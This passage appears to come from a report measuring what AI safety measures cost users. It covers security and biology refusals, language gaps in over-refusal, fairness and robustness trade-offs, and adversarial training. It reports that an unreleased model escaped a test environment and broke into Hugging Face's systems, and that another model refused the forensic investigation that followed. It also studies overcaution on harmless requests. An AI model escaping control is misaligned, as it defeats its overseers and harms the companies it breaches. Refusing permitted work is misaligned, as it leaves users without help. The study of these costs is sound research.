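The most detailed account from a professional is *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Talos, Cisco's computer security research group. Bianco uses "safety penalty" to mean the friction that arises when restrictions meant to protect the public hinder legitimate security work. His examples are a model that refuses to untangle disguised malicious code or to explain a working exploit. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the job by hand, and she may not have time for that during a live attack.

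Bianco's main case is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When staff tried to investigate with their usual cloud model, it refused the forensic request. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis later than they would have without the refusal.

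A refusal like that barely affects a refusal rate calculated per request. A company that sends 100,000 requests a year and has one refused has a refusal rate of 0.001%, even if the refusal comes during the worst security breach in its history. Security teams need the most help in emergencies, when their requests also look most like an attacker's, so refusals may well be more frequent when they do the most harm.

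Bianco does not report how long the delay lasted or how often security teams run into refusals. He may also have a commercial interest, since Cisco sells security products and he advises companies not to depend on a model whose provider can refuse a task. His recommendation to keep a second model ready is still sensible, but his account is better evidence that such refusals happen than that they are common.

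Bianco says open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders put up with restrictions without getting a better model in return. If he is right, though, a team that can run an open-weight model also loses less when its usual model refuses. Under the definition used here, a given refusal counts as the same loss for every team, but the actual damage depends on what else the team can use. Hugging Face had the skills to switch models at short notice, but Bianco says most organisations don't.

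For biology, the evidence about time and money is thinner. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional research carries some weight because it goes against the company's interest in selling the model. The other evidence is LatchBio's finding that refusals often interrupt work already under way. LatchBio sells software for this kind of analysis, so it benefits from models that answer biologists' requests, but it published the number of runs and the refusal rates.

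Neither source measured how much time working biologists lost. A laboratory could do so by giving the model a sample of last year's analyses and recording which ones it refuses. Staff could then time themselves finishing the refused analyses with a weaker model or by hand. A security team could run the same test on records of past attacks, so that it knows before the next one which steps it can't leave to the model.

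## Loss by group and the price of fairness

Two users with the same job can lose different amounts because one writes in English and the other in Vietnamese. A developer can look for such differences by grouping users, for example by language or profession, and averaging the loss within each group. This takes less data than following individual users, but a group's average can hide a few members who lose nearly everything.

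The level of a group's loss is how much its members lose on average, and the gap is the difference between that and the loss of another group or of all users. The gap can be small even when the loss is very large. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows this, although it measures the reverse of the problem here, which is how much later training damages a model's safety training. In one experiment, accuracy on a test of social bias fell by 46.9 points on average, and by only 2.1 points more for the worst-affected group. In another, accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 6.9 points on average but by 14.3 for statements about Muslims. The gap in the second experiment was more than three times as large, yet its worst-affected group lost less than a third of the average loss in the first.

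### The cost of safety training in six languages

*Who Pays More for Safety?* measures the loss from safety refusals in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Its measure is how often a judge prefers the answer of a version of the model without those refusals. The researchers tested four open models on 300 prompts per language, all harmless but chosen to look risky, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-4o translated the prompts, and GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, on usefulness alone.

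The researchers call a language's difference from English its marginal safety cost:

MSC(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

For Google's Gemma-3, the cost is 37.6% in Korean and 17.5% in English, so the marginal cost of Korean is 20.1 points. The averages for all four models are:

| Model | Cost in English | Mean cost in the other five languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
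| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

With Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, people who don't write in English lose more in all five languages. With Llama-3.3 they lose more in three of the five, and with Qwen3 they lose less in all five. The study's conclusion that they consistently lose more therefore holds only for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5.

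The gaps also rank the models very differently from the levels. Gemma-3 has by far the largest gap but the lowest cost outside English. A Korean speaker who wanted equal treatment might choose Llama-3.3, where her marginal cost is 3.8 points, although her cost there is 53.9%, compared with 37.6% for Gemma-3. (Each cost compares a model only with its own counterpart, so it doesn't show which model gives her the best answers.)

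A tie counts as half a win for each side, so 50% still means no loss. By that measure, Gemma-3's users gained from safety training in all six languages, and English speakers gained the most. Part of this apparent gain may arise because the comparison model was slightly worse at ordinary tasks. On multilingual tests, it scored 73.2% in English, while the safety-trained Gemma-3 scored 75.6%. The difference was larger in the other languages, which would make the measured gap between English speakers and other users too small, if anything.

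Refusal rates are easier to interpret. These are the shares of harmless prompts that the safety-trained models refused in the hardest of the three prompt sets, with 100 prompts per language:

| Language | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen3 (reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 12% | 10% | 17% |
| Chinese | 37% | 25% | 10% | 22% |
| Vietnamese | 53% | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| Arabic | 46% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
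| Korean | 33% | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| Thai | 41% | 16% | 7% | 10% |

Refusals explain most of the cost on these prompts but much less of it on easier ones. On one easier set, Gemma-3 refused 1% of prompts in English and 6% in Korean, yet its cost was 7.5% in English and 33% in Korean. Counting only refusals would miss much of this cost, because when both versions answered, the judge mostly preferred the one with more usable or more complete information.

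Groups can also differ in what their requests are about. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) found that harmless requests associated with particular nationalities, religions or minority identities can trigger false refusals. Such a refusal affects anyone who asks about the group, whether or not they belong to it, so sorting users by their own identity would miss part of the loss.

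### When low cost means weak protection

The study also measures each language's "safety gain", which is the percentage of dangerous requests that the version without refusals answers unsafely, minus the same percentage for the safety-trained model. A language has a "double penalty" if its cost is higher than English's and its safety gain is smaller.

According to the study, most non-English languages face a double penalty of weaker protection and higher cost, but its results show this in only 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language: four for Gemma-3, three for Llama-3.3 and two for Qwen2.5. The evidence for weaker protection is also less convincing than the evidence for higher cost. Gemma-3's safety gain was 78.4 points in English and between 76.2 and 77.5 in the four languages with a double penalty. If the test had 315 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the difference is only three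 to seven answers.

For Qwen3, by contrast, cost was lower and protection mostly weaker outside English. Its safety gain was 72.1 points in English and 65.1 in Korean, the language with the lowest cost. The researchers conclude that the low cost comes from safety training that fails to engage. It would be more accurate to say that the training engages less often, because unsafe answers still fell by at least 65 points in every language.

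A smaller experiment supports the general idea. The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that differed only in whether the training included 20,000 safety examples, all in English. The loss was largest in English, at 57.9%, and averaged 41.6% across the four other languages they could test.

The same thing could happen with a blocking classifier. One that couldn't read Thai would block no requests in Thai, harmless or harmful. Thai speakers would appear to be its best-served users because their false positive rate would be zero. A developer who publishes false positive rates by group should therefore also publish the share of harmful requests blocked in each group.

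### How well the language gaps hold up

The gaps for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 survived several checks, though some of them shrank:

| Check | Gemma-3 gap | Qwen2.5 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | +19.3 | +10.9 |
| Only pairs of answers with similar length | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Ordinary prompts that don't look risky | +6.2 | −0.1 |

An AI judge may favour longer answers, so the researchers checked the gap using only pairs of similar length, which were 66% of the total. About 30% of the gap disappeared. They used ordinary prompts to test whether the gap comes from safety training. If safety refusals caused the gap, it should vanish on such prompts, and for Qwen2.5 it did. About a third of Gemma-3's gap remained, so something else probably contributes to it.

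A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order and found slightly smaller gaps. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, judged about 100 pairs each. When both the speaker and GPT-5-mini picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody made the same comparison in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

Based on these checks, safety training probably hurts some language groups more than others in at least two of the four models. The checks don't measure the gap in everyday use, where few harmless prompts look dangerous.

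### What equal treatment can cost in total

A developer who wants to reduce a gap may have to give up some total usefulness. In Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis's *The Price of Fairness*, the price of fairness is the share of the total that is lost when a fair allocation replaces the one with the largest total:

price of fairness = (best total − fair total) / best total

They studied two fairness rules. Max-min fairness makes the smallest benefit as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Proportional fairness picks the allocation for which the parties' percentage gains and losses from switching to any other allocation would add up to zero or less.

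For example, suppose a developer employs two reviewers to release harmless requests that its classifiers have blocked. One knows biology, the other knows cybersecurity, and each has time for 100 reviews a month. Biologists need a biology review, security analysts need a cybersecurity review, and people who write software for biology laboratories need both because they trigger both classifiers.

| Rule | Biologists | Security analysts | Laboratory programmers | Total released | Price of fairness |
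|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| Max-min fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Proportional fairness | 67 | 67 | 33 | 167 | 16.7% |

Releasing the most requests overall means releasing none from the programmers, because each of theirs takes time that could release two from other users. Max-min fairness makes no adjustment for this difference, while proportional fairness releases some of the programmers' requests but factors in the time they take.

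Bertsimas and colleagues proved that with n parties, each of which could get the same maximum benefit, the price of max-min fairness is never more than

1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

We can outline the proof by scaling the benefits so that each party's maximum is 1 and letting φ be the largest benefit that all n parties can have at once. The fair total is then at least nφ.

The next step is to limit the best total. Assume that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. There must then be a set of weights, none negative and adding up to 1, for which the weighted average benefit is never above φ. No single weight can be larger than φ, since each party can reach a benefit of 1 in some outcome. In every outcome, the weighted average falls short of 1 by at least 1 − φ. Because no weight exceeds φ, the parties' unweighted shortfalls must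 add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ, or 1/φ − 1. The best total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/φ, and

fair total / best total ≥ nφ / (n + 1 − 1/φ)

The right-hand side is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². With three parties, this φ is 1/2, as in the reviewer example, and the minimum is 3/4, so the highest possible price of fairness is 25%.

For proportional fairness, Bertsimas and colleagues gave an upper limit of 1 − (2√n − 1)/n. It was valid, but an allocation problem could actually reach it only when √n was a whole number. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found the exact limit for every n. For two parties it is (2 − √3)/4. For three or more, with k as the whole-number part of √n, it is

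1 − (k − 1)/n − 1/k if n ≤ k(k + 1), and 1 − k/n − 1/(k + 1) otherwise.

| Number of parties | Max-min limit | Proportional limit, original | Proportional limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

The correction makes a noticeable difference for two parties and almost none for ten. The choice between the two fairness rules matters much more.

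These figures are upper bounds on the price of fairness, and the actual loss can be zero. A developer who treats ten language groups equally shouldn't expect to lose 67% of total usefulness. The bounds also depend on their assumptions. Cao and colleagues show that the bound rises when the parties' maximum benefits differ, and is highest when one party could gain far more than all the others, as could be the case with a drug company and a hundred occasional users.

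Without convexity, the price of fairness can approach 100% even for two parties. Suppose two laboratories each need all of the biology reviewer's time to get a project approved, and half of that time is nearly useless to either. Splitting it equally then wastes almost all of it. The developer can avoid this by alternating months between the laboratories or drawing lots, so that each gets a full review half the time.

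### Bail decisions in Florida

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, measured the loss from requiring fairness in decisions about which defendants to hold in jail before trial. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained a model to estimate each person's risk of committing a violent crime within two years.

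If a court can detain 30% of defendants and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible, it should detain everyone above a single risk threshold. In Broward County, that rule would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. To equalise such rates, the court would need a different threshold for each race. With 30% still detained, it would release some higher-risk people and detain the same number of lower-risk people instead.

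| What the rule makes equal between races | Increase in violent crime | Detainees who would go free under the single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants detained | 9% | 17% |
| Share detained among those who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
| Share detained among those with a similar number of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

These percentages compare the extra crimes with the crimes that still happen, whereas the price of fairness, as defined above, compares them with the crimes prevented. If the single threshold prevented 60 of every 100 violent crimes, a 9% rise in the other 40 would mean 3.6 more crimes, and the price of fairness would be 3.6/60, or 6%.

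The data record arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods could make white defendants look safer than they are, though they consider this less of a problem for violent crime than for minor offences.

### Four programmes with limited places

A second study found almost no price. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined programmes that offer help to more people than they can reach:

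- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, to 500 people at risk of going back to jail
- safety inspections of rental housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students in El Salvador who might drop out of school
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their targets on a crowdfunding site, a test case based on public data

The researchers measured efficiency by precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, and fairness by recall, the share of cases in need that the programme selected. Before any adjustment, recall in the mental health programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students reached 250%.

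Rodolfa and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall, keeping the number of places fixed. They tested the result on later data. Disparities shrank substantially, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. In the mental health programme, one point would be five of the 500 places.

### Why one study found a price and the other did not

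Both studies adjust thresholds by group and keep the number of selected people fixed, so both exchange some people for others. The loss from the exchange is

m × (p_out − p_in)

where m is the number of people exchanged, p_out is the average chance that a person removed from the list was a correct choice, and p_in is the same chance for the replacements. If a programme exchanges 50 people and the chances differ by 2 points, it loses one correct choice. If they differ by 20 points, it loses ten.

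In Broward County, equalizing detention rates meant replacing 17% of detainees, or about 5% of all defendants, with other defendants. The two groups' risk scores were distributed very differently. In Rodolfa and colleagues' data, many people just below the cut-off may have needed help almost as much as those just above it. That would explain their result, though the precision figures alone can't confirm it.

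The fairness rules also differ. Equal recall favours people who actually need help, which is also the programme's aim. Equal detention rates take no account of risk, so it isn't surprising that they raised violent crime the most in the bail study. But this can't be the whole explanation, because equalising detention among people who would not commit a violent crime still raised violent crime by 7%.

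The difference in units accounts for only a little of the gap between the mental health and bail results. The model's precision in the mental health programme was about 50%, so a drop of one percentage point would mean losing about 2% of correct choices, which is still smaller than the effects in the bail study.

How much safety a developer loses by closing a safeguard's gap between groups probably depends on why the gap exists. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, the Vietnamese prompts are translations of the English ones and carry the same risk. If a model refuses 53% of them in Vietnamese and 22% in English, the difference comes from errors in the training, and correcting those errors should reduce safety only a little. Virologists' harmless questions, however, look much more like an attacker's than novelists' questions do, so a single threshold blocks more of them, just as a single threshold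 in Broward County detained more black defendants. To give both professions the same false positive rate, a developer would have to relax the threshold in virology, where missing a harmful request could do the most damage.

The right comparison also depends on the safeguard. Blocking a harmless request resembles detaining someone who would not have committed a crime, so a developer should compare the groups' false positive rates rather than their overall block rates, which also depend on how many attackers each group includes. A trusted access programme with limited places is more like the mental health programme, so the developer should compare the share of eligible people in each group who get in.

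Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the harm to wrongly detained people without separate thresholds, and each has a counterpart here. Courts could collect more data to improve their risk estimates, as a developer could collect more examples in Vietnamese. They could also raise the threshold for everyone, or make mistakes less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them, much as fallback gives a user a weaker answer instead of none.

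### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

A gap between two groups disappears if the better-off group loses as much as the other. This is called levelling down, and Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell raised it in 2023 as an objection to common fairness methods in machine learning. A developer who has promised to equalise false positive rates for English and Vietnamese requests could do so by blocking more harmless English ones, which would not help Vietnamese speakers.

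Suppose 80% of a system's users write in English and 20% in Vietnamese. A classifier costs the first group 2% of the system's usefulness and the second group 10%, and the developer considers four changes:

| Change | English loss | Vietnamese loss | Gap in points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 8 | 3.6% |
| Block more harmless English requests | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Relax the Vietnamese threshold and tighten the English one | 6% | 6% | 0 | 6% |
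| Improve the classifier, mostly in English | 0.5% | 9% | 8.5 | 2.2% |
| Improve the classifier in Vietnamese | 2% | 3% | 1 | 2.2% |

Blocking more English requests reduces the gap as much as sharing the loss equally, and more than either improvement to the classifier, but it helps nobody. Sharing the loss helps Vietnamese speakers but harms a larger group. The bail rules similarly release some black defendants and detain some white defendants in their place. One can object to such transfers, but they aren't pure levelling down, because some people benefit.

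Improving the classifier mostly in English helps both groups but widens the gap between them. The average loss is the same as after the improvement in Vietnamese, but the loss in Vietnamese is 9% after the English improvement and 3% after the Vietnamese one.

The gap itself matters when the groups compete. If two students take the same exam and only one can get help from the system, the other is at a disadvantage even if her own loss hasn't changed. Levelling down would remove that disadvantage, but so would improving the classifier in Vietnamese, which would leave both students with more help. The case for levelling down is strongest when no improvement is possible. That doesn't seem true of the language gaps in Gemma-3, since other models have much smaller ones.

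Max-min fairness avoids levelling down because it holds one group back only when that helps a group at least as badly off. Training a model for its worst-off group follows a similar idea. A simpler safeguard is to set a ceiling on every group's loss and require that no group end up worse off than before. With a ceiling of 4%, only the improvement in Vietnamese would pass.

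## Worst-case loss and the price of robustness

A worst-case loss is the largest loss in a stated set of cases, and it can depend more on which cases are in the set than on the safeguard. When the cases are groups, a ceiling on every group's loss also limits the worst-case loss.

### How the set changes the answer

In the example of 1,000 users who each send 100 harmless requests, Safeguard A blocks one request from each user, and Safeguard B blocks 80 requests from each of ten specialists. Each user's requests form ten tasks of ten, and the loss on a task is the share of its requests that the safeguard blocks.

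| Set of cases | Worst case under A | Worst case under B |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks | 10% | 80% to 100% |
| Users | 1% | 80% |
| Twenty professions of 50 users, with all the specialists in one | 1% | 16% |
| Two language groups of 500 users, with five specialists in each | 1% | 0.8% |

B is eighty times as costly as A for the worst-off user, but slightly cheaper for the worst-off language group.

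Splitting a group cannot lower the worst-case loss. A group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so at least one part loses at least as much as the whole. An analyst who keeps splitting will eventually isolate a single blocked request, with a loss of 100%, while merging all the groups gives the overall average. When Mercor merged its observability and integration tests of Fable 5, for example, the largest drop shrank from 19.3 points to about 10.

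An analyst should therefore choose the set before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer can hide bad cases by merging them into larger groups, and a critic can keep dividing the groups until one looks very bad.

### The average over the worst-off users

A maximum also does not measure how many people are badly affected. Safeguard B would have the same worst-case loss whether it blocked 80% of requests from one specialist or from 500. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean loss over a chosen share of cases, starting from the worst.

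| Users included | Tail average under A | Tail average under B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1% | 80% |
| Worst 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Worst 50% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Worst 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone | 1% | 0.8% |

The specialists are 1% of users, so for any larger share α, B's tail average is 0.8% ÷ α. B has the smaller average loss only when the average covers more than the worst-affected 80% of users. Its mean is lower only because it includes the many users who lose nothing.

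*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines the tail average another way, as the largest weighted mean over subgroups when no subgroup can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. The same definition works for individual users. With α at 10%, each specialist can have up to ten times the usual 0.1% weight, so the ten can have 10% of the weight together, and the tail average is 10% of 80%, or 8%. The result is the ordinary mean when α is 100%, because nobody's weight can rise, and it approaches the maximum as α approaches zero.

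*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) applies this idea to groups that nobody has named in advance, since disadvantaged groups often lie where several characteristics overlap and are hard to list. Its method estimates the worst average performance in any subpopulation above a given size. For a chosen level of acceptable performance, it can also find the size α* above which every subpopulation does at least that well. For example, if a developer accepts a loss of 4%, α* for Safeguard B is 20%, since 0.8% ÷ 20% = 4%. Any group of at least a fifth of the users loses no more than 4% on average, but a smaller group might lose more. Safeguard A meets the same limit for a group of any size.

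The method covers only subpopulations that can be defined by the chosen characteristics. If the developer records each user's language but not their profession, and the specialists are spread evenly across languages, the worst loss the method can detect under B is 0.8%.

### Protection against a limited number of bad outcomes

The word "robust" usually refers to a different kind of worst case, in which the uncertain thing is what will go wrong. Robust optimisation is a way of choosing a plan that still works when some of the numbers behind it turn out badly. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), studied how much such protection costs if everything then goes as expected:

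price of robustness = (best expected result − expected result of the robust plan) / best expected result

The price of robustness has the same form as the price of fairness, but the planner gives up part of the total for protection against the worst case instead of for a more equal division.

Their main illustration is a knapsack problem. A planner chooses from 200 items, each with a value and a weight, and wants the most value without exceeding a total weight of 4,000. The expected weights run from 20 to 29, and each true weight may differ from the expected one by up to 10%. The most cautious plan assumes that every item will be as heavy as possible. Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget, Γ, for how many items can reach their maximum weight at once, and require the plan to hold whichever items those are:

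expected weight of the chosen items + the Γ largest possible excesses among them ≤ 4,000

| Budget Γ | Value of the plan | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | 0% |
| About 37 | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

With a budget of about 37 items, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%. The planner gets nearly complete protection but gives up less than a third of what full protection would require, because 200 separate errors rarely all fall in the same direction. For n items, the chance of failure is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the necessary budget grows with the square root of n. For 20,000 items, the same guarantee would need a budget of about 359, less than 2% of the items.

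This tradeoff depends on the errors being independent and as likely to help as to hurt. A company that plans its work around an AI model can't assume that. If the developer tightens a biology classifier, all the company's biology tasks may fail on the same day, so the budget would have to cover the whole group of tasks. Attackers are even harder to plan for, because they look for the combination that does the most damage.

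When a safety measure protects against misuse, its cost is a price of robustness, because the developer gives up some usefulness to honest users, the expected case, to limit the harm from attacks. This price was very high for the prototype Constitutional Classifiers, which refused about 44% of traffic. A developer who plans for the worst attack can still choose whether to measure the resulting cost by the average user or the worst-off one.

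### Training a model for its worst group

A developer can also use a worst case as the target of training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In this setting, "loss" means a penalty for wrong answers, not usefulness taken away by a safeguard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

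minimise over models θ: max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive the worst-group objective from the aim of training a model that does well on any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

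One of their tests, Waterbirds, uses photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The other two tests have similar shortcuts. In CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, where the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

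| Test | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, the worst group gained 27.7 points and the average fell by 3.5, a price of 3.6%.

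The drop in average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted, and here the weights follow the lopsided mix of the training data. If the four groups had equal weights, the ordinary model could average at most 90.9%, even if it were perfect on the other three groups. The group DRO model would average at least 91.4%, its accuracy on its worst group. Group DRO would therefore improve the average as well as the worst case. The same argument holds for CelebA.

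The method fails when large networks learn their training examples perfectly, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is nothing left to improve. With standard settings, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst CelebA group. The gains appeared only after Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the examples so closely, for instance by ending training early.

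They also added a term to each group's loss, C/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. The term makes training focus on small groups, whose results tend to get worse on new data. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%, which was most of the total drop in average accuracy. A larger C improved results for small groups and worsened them for large ones.

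Results on medical data were less encouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several such methods on subpopulations of patients, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the whole dataset. Simpler changes, such as sampling the groups equally, typically did better than DRO. The researchers behind Waterbirds had built in a misleading shortcut and chose the groups to expose it, but patient groups probably differ for many reasons that reweighting can't fix, including how predictable their illnesses are. According to the study, the group with the lowest score may also simply have the hardest cases. The loss table avoids some of that problem by comparing each group with its own result without the safety measure.

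### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Researchers have measured the trade-offs of robustness for longest in image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by finding the most damaging small change to each training picture and training the model to classify the altered version correctly. It minimises the mean, over pictures, of the worst-case loss over permitted changes, so it combines two of the summaries described here.

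Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this protection can unavoidably reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. In their example, a model must choose between two labels. One strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it. Many weak clues together are right more than 99% of the time, but the attacker can reverse their combined signal by shifting each one slightly.

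Consider the 5% of ordinary cases in which the strong clue is wrong and the weak ones are right. To get more than 95% of all cases right, the model has to follow the weak clues in some of these. But an attacked case with a correct strong clue has exactly the same appearance, and there the weak clues are wrong. Such cases make up 95% of attacked cases and only 5% of ordinary ones, so each point of accuracy gained this way loses 19 under attack. In general, if a model's ordinary error rate is δ and the strong clue is right with probability p, then

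accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong clue has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the clues themselves cause the trade-off.

The theorem doesn't show that real pictures are like this, but Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on untouched pictures and 0% under attack. Adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. On handwritten digits, mild protection didn't reduce accuracy on untouched pictures.

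The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk since then. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, has 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack, better than the 2018 model on both. This 2024 model used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary model might also have improved with those resources, so the comparison with 2018 shows progress but not how much ordinary accuracy is still lost to robustness.

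Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, estimated that price for 186 robust models by comparing them with ordinary ones. These are the mean differences in accuracy on untouched pictures:

| Test | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every pixel value may change slightly | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
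| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and larger pictures | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The second column of losses is closer to the definition of cost used here, although about half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. The losses in the first column also include the advantage of better networks. Even the best recent models show a loss in that column. The most robust ImageNet model scored 78.8% on unaltered pictures, 12.2 points below the best ordinary model.

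The set of permitted changes has a large effect too. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different strengths:

| Largest change to a pixel value in training | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Accuracy under an attack of that strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 88.6% |
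| 2 | 93.2% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| 8 | 86.4% | 45.1% |

Protection against the weakest attack lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by 0.7 points, which is well worthwhile because the unprotected network gets only 50.4% right under that attack. From level 2 onwards, each doubling of the permitted change roughly doubles the loss. If attackers used the strongest attack on some pictures and left the rest alone, they would have to attack more than about 17% of pictures for the last network to be more accurate overall than the unprotected one. If an error under attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary error, the last network does less total damage once attackers target more than about 2% of pictures.

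Hou and Liu's own method is a single network that takes the expected strength of the attack as an input. It scored 94.6% on untouched CIFAR-10 pictures and 46.6% under the strongest attack, nearly eliminating the usual loss of accuracy on untouched pictures. It did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where the larger of their two networks scored 21.8% under the strongest attack, compared with 39.6% for one trained only for that attack. A developer also has to estimate how strong the attack will be, though Hou and Liu report that the method tolerates wrong estimates.

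When an image-text model is made robust, a single test score can hide most of the accuracy it loses. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares several robust versions of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures to descriptions. One earlier method, TeCoA, briefly retrained CLIP on ImageNet pictures altered to fool it. This raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 75.5% to 80.1%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 32.5% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers find difficult. The mean loss over six picture-recognition tests was 10.5 points.

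Wang and colleagues instead trained their model on attacked pictures from the start, using data from across the web. It scored 74.8% on untouched ImageNet pictures and 60% under attack, while the best ordinary CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. They describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as little or none, which fits ImageNet but not ImageNet-A, where their model scored 46.1% and ordinary CLIP 77.5%. Robustness may not have caused that 31-point gap, since OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on different data, scored only 46.5%. To measure the loss from robust training alone, they would need an ordinary model with the same design and training data.

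The trade-off had therefore shrunk by 2026 but not disappeared. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes lower accuracy on unaltered images as a frequent result of greater robustness.

### Why the largest measured loss is usually too large

Every measured loss contains some error, and the largest of many losses is likely to be one that error exaggerated. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 benchmarks before and after safety training, and the training has no effect on any of them. Each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points, which is about what two separate runs on 800 questions would give at 80% accuracy. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest apparent loss will still be about 3.7 points on average.

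| Benchmarks tested | Average of the largest apparent loss when no true loss exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

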